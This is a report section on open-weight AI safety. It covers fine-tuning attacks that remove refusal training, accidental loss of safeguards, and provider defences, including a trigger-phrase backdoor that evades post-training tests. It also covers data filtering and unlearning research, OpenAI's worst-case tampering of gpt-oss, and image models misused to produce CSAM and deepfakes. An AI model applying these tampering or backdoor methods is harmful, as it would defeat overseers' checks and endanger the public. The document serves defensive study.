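Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found similar inconsistency with far fewer attempts. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models, 20 times each, and had another model judge whether they refused, partly complied or complied. The verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Copyright requests were by far the least consistent. Of the 112 requests, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same verdict. Inconsistency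 about song lyrics is less serious than inconsistency about weapons, but 22% of the 118 hacking requests were also unstable. The 15 self-harm requests were the most consistent, though that is too few to support much of a conclusion.

Hosted models also leak, and popular ones have more chances to. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once a day. A large service may well produce more harmful answers than all local copies of a less popular model combined.

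Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures at up to about a thousand times as many requests as the developer has tested, so that the developer can fix them before they occur. The developer of an open-weight model can make the same forecast before publishing the weights, but it can't fix any failures it missed in the copies already in circulation. Those copies will go on leaking at the same rate.

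### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

A person with the weights can remove refusal training deliberately. In 2023, several groups of researchers showed that a little fine-tuning could undo a developer's safety work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did this to a small Llama 2 assistant and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, did it to eight models from five organisations. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did it to the largest Llama 2 assistant, which had been the most capable open-weight model at its release.

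| Experiment | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Less than $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues (2023) | Llama 2 7B | 100 | Not stated | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues (2023) | Eight models | 100 | One hour on one processor | Models produced harmful content and still answered ordinary questions well |
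| Lermen and colleagues (2023) | Llama 2 70B | Withheld | Less than $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |

The altered models lost little of their usefulness. Lermen and colleagues' version of Llama 2 scored 0.63 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 0.62 for the original. The researchers kept the modified weights and training examples private to prevent misuse.

The 2024 work by Qi, Panda and colleagues suggests why 100 examples can outweigh the thousands or millions that developers use for safety training. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 assistant on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two adjustments to the weights, to 76.4% after four and to 87.9% after six. The fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the model's replies the most, which is also where refusal training has most of its effect. The examples mainly have to stop the model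 from opening with a refusal. They don't have to teach it each dangerous subject, because it already has that knowledge. This would explain why the models in the 2023 experiments also complied with harmful requests that were not among their training examples.

These models are now old, and developers have since tried stronger protections. One is unlearning, further training that aims to remove a harmful ability or make it hard to restore. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that people can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Ordinary refusal training is unlikely to do better, since unlearning is meant to withstand fine-tuning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the technical safeguards for open-weight models as "immature" overall.

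### A test of 21 open-weight models

Most of these experiments covered one or a few models and measured harm in different ways, so they are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to about 8 billion weights. Two kinds of tampering imitated well-meant fine-tuning, and the other seven were deliberate attempts to remove refusals.

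For each combination of model and tampering method, the researchers tried many variations and kept the most harmful one, as a determined attacker would. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They discarded any version that lost more than a tenth of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

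This last rule matters because crude tampering can badly damage a model's abilities. When the researchers ignored the rule and sought only the highest harm score, one version of Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. Such a model readily complies with harmful requests but may not be capable enough to help anyone cause harm.

Even with the rule in place, all 21 models, including five versions with tamper-resistant training, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defences, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

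Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller follow-up test. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on 64 harmful examples. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller version.

Starting from an assistant instead of a base model did not consistently help either. After tampering, Qwen3 assistants generally scored a little lower than their base models, which might mean that the assistant training gave them some resistance. Llama 3 assistants tended to score higher than their base models. They refused about as often after tampering, but wrote better answers when they complied. Training that makes a model more helpful can also benefit someone who has removed its refusals.

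The results have limits. The score measures whether an answer looks specific and convincing, but an answer can look that way and still be wrong. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that a model would help a criminal in practice, which also depends on what the model knows and what the person could have found elsewhere. Some models were not very safe to begin with; Mistral 7B's assistant scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. The largest model in the study had 70 billion weights, fewer than gpt-oss-120b, so the study didn't directly test the most capable open-weight models of 2026.

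It would still be unwise to expect those models to do much better. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently burdensome. OpenAI assumed the same about determined attackers in the warning it published with the gpt-oss weights. On the present evidence, refusal training on a local copy deters people who won't even look for a copy that somebody else has altered, but does little to stop anyone else.

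### Losing safeguards by accident

Many people weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on public collections of ordinary instructions, of the kind developers use to make a model more helpful. With one collection, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. With another, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively.

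Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. New training can erase the effects of earlier training because it changes the same weights. Helpfulness may also conflict with harmlessness, so that a model trained only to follow instructions refuses less often. In both models, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects, perhaps because the original safety training had covered some subjects better than others.

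The effect persists in later models. In the TamperBench experiments, harmless fine-tuning raised harm scores with little loss of ability, though deliberate tampering raised them much more. The assistant version of Llama 3 8B had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A model that has lost part of its refusal training by accident will probably still decline many harmful requests.

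Cleaning the training data only partly helps. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) examines models that developers had fine-tuned to interpret images as well as text. The training set contained some harmful samples. Researchers removed them and retrained two sizes of one model, but this only partially restored its safety.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on completely different topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Those researchers used insecure code deliberately, but a company could train on flawed code without noticing.

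Accidental loss of refusals matters most to people who trust the product. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for teenagers. The staff assume the developer has dealt with safety and test only whether the tutor explains algebra well. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, a pupil may be the first to find out.

The developer's safety tests offer no assurance about an altered model, because they were done on different weights. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that one tested open-weight model can give rise to any number of altered versions that would have failed the same tests, and that nobody has to test these versions before use. Their paper argues for restricting access to the most capable models, but the point also applies for someone who favours open release. An organisation that adapts a model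 needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### When the provider does the fine-tuning

The cheapest attack in the 2023 experiments worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model whose weights the researchers never had. They uploaded ten examples, OpenAI's system fine-tuned the model on them, and the researchers got access to an altered version that would comply with almost any harmful request. Keeping the weights private does not protect refusal training if customers can pay to fine-tune the model.

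Hossain and colleagues divide defences into those that a developer builds in before release, those that work during fine-tuning and those that repair a model afterwards. A provider that runs the fine-tuning can use all three, but the developer of an open-weight model can count only on what it built in before release.

A provider that offers fine-tuning can start by screening the examples that customers upload. In 2023, OpenAI's checks flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples, and three publicly available filters each caught 17% or fewer. GPT-4, acting as a judge, caught all 100, so better screening was possible. But the researchers also wrote ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful. None of the filters, including GPT-4, caught these, and fine-tuning on them still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers to 87.3%. Screening also requires the provider to inspect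 honest customers' data, which may be confidential.

The provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without them. Adding safety examples to one of the harmless collections reduced the rate from 31.8% to roughly 20%. In both cases, the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

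Finally, the provider can test the altered model and refuse to run it if it fails. This would catch most accidental damage, but a skilled attacker might get past it by training the model to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears in the request. The researchers built such a model, and it gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests but 63.3% of those that included the phrase.

Toh and Jain write that a provider can detect and revoke an attack made through its fine-tuning service. Revoking is straightforward because the altered model stays on the provider's servers. Detection is less certain, since OpenAI failed to notice the 2023 attacks. Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publication and expected it might add protections, so their figures apply to the service as it was then. Even when every check on the training data fails, the provider can still apply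 its usual access moderation to the altered model.

Some of these measures can also help people who fine-tune local copies. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source developers build training software that adds safety examples by default. A school or small company might then keep most of a model's refusals even if it didn't know that fine-tuning could weaken them. Someone who wants to remove the refusals could still switch the default off.

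## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a released model

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can use it. A developer could instead try to release a model that never learned the dangerous material or has truly lost it. An attacker who removed that model's refusals would gain much less, even on a local copy that nobody monitors.

Developers have three main ways to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a released model. In data filtering, they remove material on a dangerous subject from the training text before training, so that the model never learns it. In unlearning, they try to make a trained model lose its knowledge of a subject, for example by pushing it towards random guesses whenever the subject comes up. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate attacks, such as fine-tuning the model or disturbing its internal activity,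 and adjust the weights until the harmful ability stays suppressed despite those attacks.

Developers usually apply unlearning and tamper-resistant training to a model they already have, which makes both fairly easy to try. Filtering the training data is a bigger commitment because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch.

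### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested filtering on models they trained themselves (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in what the team had removed from that text. To avoid handling truly dangerous information, the researchers targeted a proxy, biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

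Their filter had two stages. First, an existing language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, and a simple program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents passed this search and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether each remaining document was about the unwanted biology or only shared some of its vocabulary. Because the word search had already cleared most of the text, the classifier needed only about 0.83% of the computing power used to train a model.

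Filtering also removes some harmless text, and the team preferred to delete too much rather than too little. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part with more specialised material. Using the classifier in the final part reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%.

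The researchers tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four possible answers to each question. A model could beat random guessing on it without knowing the material. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the team had trained its models only until they could pass 50%. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. The other had 1,076 questions and hid the choices, and the researchers checked which answer the model rated as most probable.

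The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer choices were hidden. When the choices were visible, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no overall loss outside biology.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. This took up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training defences. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

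Another attack, which disturbed the models' internal activity, was surprisingly effective at raising scores on the test with visible answer choices. Scores did not rise in the same way when the choices were hidden, so the researchers suspect that the models had become better at guessing and had not recovered any biology knowledge.

These were small models with no assistant training, and they were less capable than other open-weight models of their size. The tests measured factual recall, which is only one thing a person would need from a model to build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that a different attack might succeed where theirs failed.

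### Why defences added after training fail sooner

Circuit breaking trains a model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles its internal activity, while its activity on other subjects stays the same. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, circuit breaking suppressed biological knowledge about as well as filtering did until someone changed the weights.

Other post-training defences have the same weakness. People who propose a new one often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps and many fail within dozens. This includes methods designed specifically to resist tampering. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

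The likely explanation, as with refusals, is that these defences suppress an ability without removing it. A model trained on filtered data lacks the ability, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. Each tamper-resistant training method so far has also prepared models for only a narrow range of attacks, so an attacker can choose one outside that range.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching their models false biology. They had another model write false versions of the 24,453 documents that had supplied the filter's key terms, then mixed the false versions into the final part of training. These gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

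A more promising approach is to suppress knowledge while the model is still being trained. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data. At intervals, it also adjusted the model's weights to make medical text less predictable to the model, whereas ordinary training makes text more predictable. To bring the resulting model of 1 billion weights up to an unfiltered model's performance, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and the model was even smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

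### Whether filtering works on larger models

Some evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability by the same amount while harming other abilities less. In their largest models, learning the removed subject took 7,000 times as much computing power with filtering as without it. They could still train a filtered model to behave as they wanted when medical questions came up, so a model doesn't need to know a subject well to learn how to handle questions about it.

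One explanation for the trend is that a small model improves on any text mostly by learning general language patterns, which filtering doesn't affect. A larger model has already learned those patterns and improves mainly by absorbing specialist facts, so it loses more when those facts are missing.

But the trend might not continue. The gpt-oss-120b model has about 17 times as many weights as the largest model in any of these filtering experiments. Larger models can also learn more from fewer examples, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether they therefore need more thorough filtering. A filter that misses one document in a hundred may be good enough for a small model but not for a large one. Much of the internet is in languages that a filter built for English would handle badly. Models can also piece together knowledge from scattered hints, so a dangerous ability might emerge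 from documents that each look harmless.

Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary writing, already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2's training data left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes plants and animals), and ESM3-open's left out many viral proteins. The paper treats the durability of filtering in such models as an open question, so results from text models can't establish that filtering is durable in these releases.

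### Facts that the user supplies

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models performed well. A person with a local copy could therefore supply documents or connect the model to a search tool.

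Circuit breaking helped with this problem because it disrupts the model's handling of a subject regardless of where the facts come from. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. But an attacker with the weights could fine-tune the model and then give it the documents, and none of the defences withstood this combination.

How much this weakens filtering depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if dangerous material is easy to find with a search tool, a person could find it without the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. The same may be true of models, so a filtered model with a search tool might be less helpful than an unfiltered one. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The argument is also weaker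 when a person has plenty of documents but can't understand them, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult text.

The same limit can be useful for a hosted model. The provider could train a single filtered model and give it access to a database of sensitive biology only when it is working for a trusted user. A developer can't impose that condition on a local copy.

### Subjects and tendencies

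Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than for others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which teams led by Maini and by Li removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the Maini team's models themselves and found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning.

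Their proposed explanation is that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. If a developer removes the few papers that describe a laboratory technique, the model is unlikely to work out the technique from novels and news reports. Toxicity and willingness to comply are tendencies that don't require special facts. A model that can write dialogue and follow instructions already has the skills to be insulting or go along with a harmful request. Maini, Li and their colleagues suggested that a model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

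It isn't yet established which kinds of knowledge can be kept out of a model by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole scientific or engineering domains but not for some narrower scientific topics, perhaps because the rest of the field supplies enough context to fill a small gap. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely connected skills, such as attacking and defending computers. A developer who removed everything useful to a hacker would probably also remove much of what a security team needs.

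Content that encourages self-harm depends mostly on a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. None of these experiments tested such content, but a model needs only ordinary language and a tendency to agree with the user to validate someone's despair or endorse a dangerous plan. Specific factual information might be easier to filter, although it overlaps with medicine and with material written to prevent self-harm. Removing all discussion of the subject could also make a model worse at recognising when someone is in danger. Data filtering is therefore unlikely to work as well for self-harm content as it may for biological weapons, and a local copy would still depend on refusal training that its user can undo.

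### A model with removable parts

Filtering also creates a commercial problem. A vaccine researcher who pays for a hosted model may need the same virology knowledge that a developer wants to keep out of an open-weight release, and training two separate models is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a joint attempt by Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio to produce both models from a single training run.

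The network has a large core and several small modules, each assigned to one subject. In the main experiment, these were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. When the network trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module both process it. The training program always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only about half the time, so specialist knowledge tends to collect in the module. On general text, the program adjusts the core and sometimes switches on a random module, which trains the core to work with or without one. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

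Roland and colleagues tested the method on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. It nearly matched filtering at every size, but produced five versions of a model with the computing power needed for one. It resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did and much better than an unlearning method. The gap between what a model lost and what it kept also widened with model size.

The method performed better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels. On the subjects they were meant to lack, the filtered models did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the modular models did as well as one that had completed 60%. This is probably because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the network learns from unlabelled virology texts. This could be valuable in practice because no filter catches everything.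 The 60% figure partly reflects knowledge of general English, which makes up much of the skill needed to predict the next word of a virology paper.

These results don't show that the modular method could withstand a serious attack. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*, and expect that a more persistent attacker would recover some of the lost ability. They also don't know whether turning such a model into an assistant would weaken the separation between core and modules. Clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one.

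Researchers have suggested that a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing a model's weights. Anthropic mentioned the research in its July 2026 statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The company has an obvious interest in the idea because it would let a developer keep selling the full model while giving away a reduced one, which is also why companies might adopt it.

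### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can't know how well any of these defences works without attacking the model before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

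The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its abilities. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles like those in student and professional competitions.

On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Hacking performance hardly improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither version could complete any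 of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered gpt-oss with other models. OpenAI's closed model o3 did better on every hacking test and on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model at biology, but usually only slightly better than DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3. In additional tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

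The comparison had flaws in both directions. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But it didn't try retraining gpt-oss on the documents it had filtered out, which might have made the model more dangerous. The choice of o3 as a benchmark was also favourable. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, but was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology.

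Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases, as Tse and colleagues also recognise, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models may eventually cross the High threshold. Their reassuring results apply to a model from August 2025 and can't be carried over to more capable successors.

The study also suggests that weak filtering may have little effect. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology collections roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested whether the cut mattered by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. After they trained both to comply with unsafe requests, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the text on a subject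 may leave enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues take the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that success depends on the details of a filter, which developers seldom publish. A statement that a company filtered its data is therefore weak evidence of safety on its own.

### How often developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten open-weight language model families released between January and October 2025, one from each of the organisations with the most downloads. The documentation for six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, in some cases in only a few sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only the documentation for gpt-oss included results from its developer's own attempts to tamper with the model. Developers may run tests they don't describe, but outsiders can't check those tests.

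Their survey predates the main releases of 2026, such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, so it doesn't show whether those developers ran such tests. The useful results in a model's documentation are those for deliberately altered versions, because an attacker would not use an original with a high refusal rate.

Even a good tampering test gives limited assurance. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A failed attack may mean the model is safe, or that the testers missed a better attack.

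### The price of an attack

Casper and colleagues argue that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The ten-thousand-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took longer, about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would come to roughly $100 if each processor cost $3 an hour to rent. They used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the text on which the models had originally trained. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost.

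They reply that suitable data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and that material was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information. They estimate that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a great deal of expert help. A novice would have trouble choosing accurate and relevant documents, because this takes some of the expertise that the novice wanted from the model. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has established how good the data must be or how much effort it would take to assemble.

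The data also has to be collected only once, because if a capable group restored a model's dangerous knowledge and published the result, everyone else could download it. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that Hugging Face already hosted about 7,000 models that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Those people mostly had to remove refusals, which is much easier than teaching a model knowledge it lacks, and someone with a working weapons assistant might prefer to keep it secret. Still, a developer can't assume that every attacker will start from nothing. The documents a developer filters out would give an attacker a training set, so they need protection too, and O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private.

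How well filtering protects a released model depends on the attacker. It could be a serious obstacle for a lone novice with a few hundred dollars. It would matter much less to a government laboratory, which has experts and data and may have little need for the model. The hardest cases lie between these two, such as a well-funded group with programmers but no biologists. Zhang recommends that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before testing. Otherwise, two developers could both call their models resistant to tampering even if one had tested against an amateur working for an afternoon and the other against a professional team with a million dollars.

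## Image models and child sexual abuse material

Data filtering works best in text models when the removed material is technical and hard to replace. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) differs because producing it takes no specialist knowledge, and people already widely misuse image models to make it.

US law defines CSAM as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. British law also covers AI-generated images, whether or not they look like photographs. Many of these images have real victims. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline legally permitted to view and assess CSAM, have found custom models that offenders trained on pictures of a survivor the analysts call Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders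 can make new abuse images of her indefinitely.

The IWF knows of no evidence that wholly synthetic images could give offenders a harmless substitute, as some people have argued. It cites a 2021 survey by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, in which 37% of 5,171 respondents reported seeking contact with children after viewing CSAM. The survey predates today's image models and relied on self-reports, so it can't show that viewing led respondents to seek contact. It is still a good reason not to assume that synthetic images would keep offenders away from children.

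### How an image model can produce illegal images

A text-to-image model learns from pictures with captions. In the most common design, a training program adds random noise to the pictures and adjusts the model's weights until the model can remove the noise, using the captions as a guide. The finished model turns pure noise into a new picture that fits the user's description. It doesn't hold a conversation, so it can't reply to a request with a refusal.

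A model might produce CSAM because its training data contained some, but deleting every illegal picture wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen many elephants and many umbrellas can usually produce an elephant with an umbrella, even if no training picture showed one. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may therefore be able to produce CSAM without having seen any.

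Users can also adapt a model after its release. Fine-tuning on a small set of images can teach the model a subject that the developer left out, or the likeness of a particular person. People often store the changes in a small add-on file, which is easy to copy and works offline. The IWF says such files have moved production from technical specialists to ordinary users.

A filter supplied with an image model is a separate program, so the user of a local copy can leave it off, just as they can with a text model's filter.

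### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known case of CSAM in training data concerns LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion captioned pictures. Developers used parts of it to train some of the most popular image models. LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, said in 2023 that its datasets contained only links to pictures on the public web, and that it had run its own filters to remove illegal content before release.

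In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of instances of known CSAM in the dataset, which the filters had missed. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of online services. He mainly used hash matching, in which software computes a short code (a hash) from each picture and compares it with the codes of pictures that child-protection organisations have already identified. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that nobody on the team viewed abuse images. The team sent the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and a Canadian organisation confirmed them where possible.

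The team examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, some of which appeared more than once, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The researchers called this "a significant undercount". Hash matching can find only images that have already been identified, but Thiel also used other methods to find new candidates, and outside organisations verified many of them.

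Before the discovery, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that the dataset contained CSAM, 404 Media reported. In one chat, a researcher asked about illegal data, and somebody replied that they had tried to eliminate it but could give "no guarantee".

LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The Decoder notes that many of these links were probably dead already, so the number is an upper limit on how many still led to known CSAM. LAION says the new version contains no links that its partners had identified as suspect by July 2024, but this claim doesn't cover material they hadn't yet found.

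Even 2,236 links would be only about one in 2.5 million of the dataset's entries. Nobody has established how much these pictures contributed to the resulting models' abilities, and because the models can combine separate subjects, they might have produced CSAM without them. This does not excuse the dataset, since every one of those pictures records the abuse of a child. Removing known CSAM is therefore a minimum obligation for developers, but it does not by itself make a model safe.

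The cleaned dataset also didn't change any model that developers had already trained. People with old copies of the data could compare them with the new version and delete the removed links, but this was voluntary. Thiel recommended limiting the spread of an older open-weight model trained on the data, telling Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". He could suggest only this because the model's developer couldn't retrieve the copies that people already had.

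### Custom models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how often people adapt image models to depict a specific person. They searched a large site for sharing image models and found 34,439 variants tagged as depicting a "celebrity", which were downloaded 14.9 million times in total between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Some of those people were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

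The researchers then looked more closely at variants of two popular families of open-weight image models on two sites, and labelled 2,083 of them as deepfake models. About 96% of these depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that anyone depicted had consented. Many had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use, even though the main site banned sexual pictures of real people. The site enforced this rule on the sample pictures that advertised a model, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual samples.

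A small group of people made many of the variants. The 34,439 variants came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half the accounts had uploaded only one. Money seems to have played little part, since users had tipped the makers only about $1,500 altogether.

New uploads jumped in August 2024, when a company released a more capable open-weight image model. By December, 44% of the add-on files for that model on the main site were for making deepfakes. The timing suggests how quickly people start using a better model to make deepfakes, though it doesn't prove that the release caused the jump.

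These figures count models and downloads, so they don't measure how many pictures people made or how many of those were sexual. The researchers generated no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons. The study is also almost entirely about adults. The main site banned models for making photorealistic pictures of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no such models. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and removing roughly five to ten such models a month.

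The public site's rules kept such models off its own pages, but people exchanged them elsewhere. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet accessible only with special software. They included likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors and young athletes.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The IWF publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated CSAM. News reports often place them side by side although they count different things.

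| Number | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8,029 | 2025 | AI-generated images and videos that showed realistic child sexual abuse |
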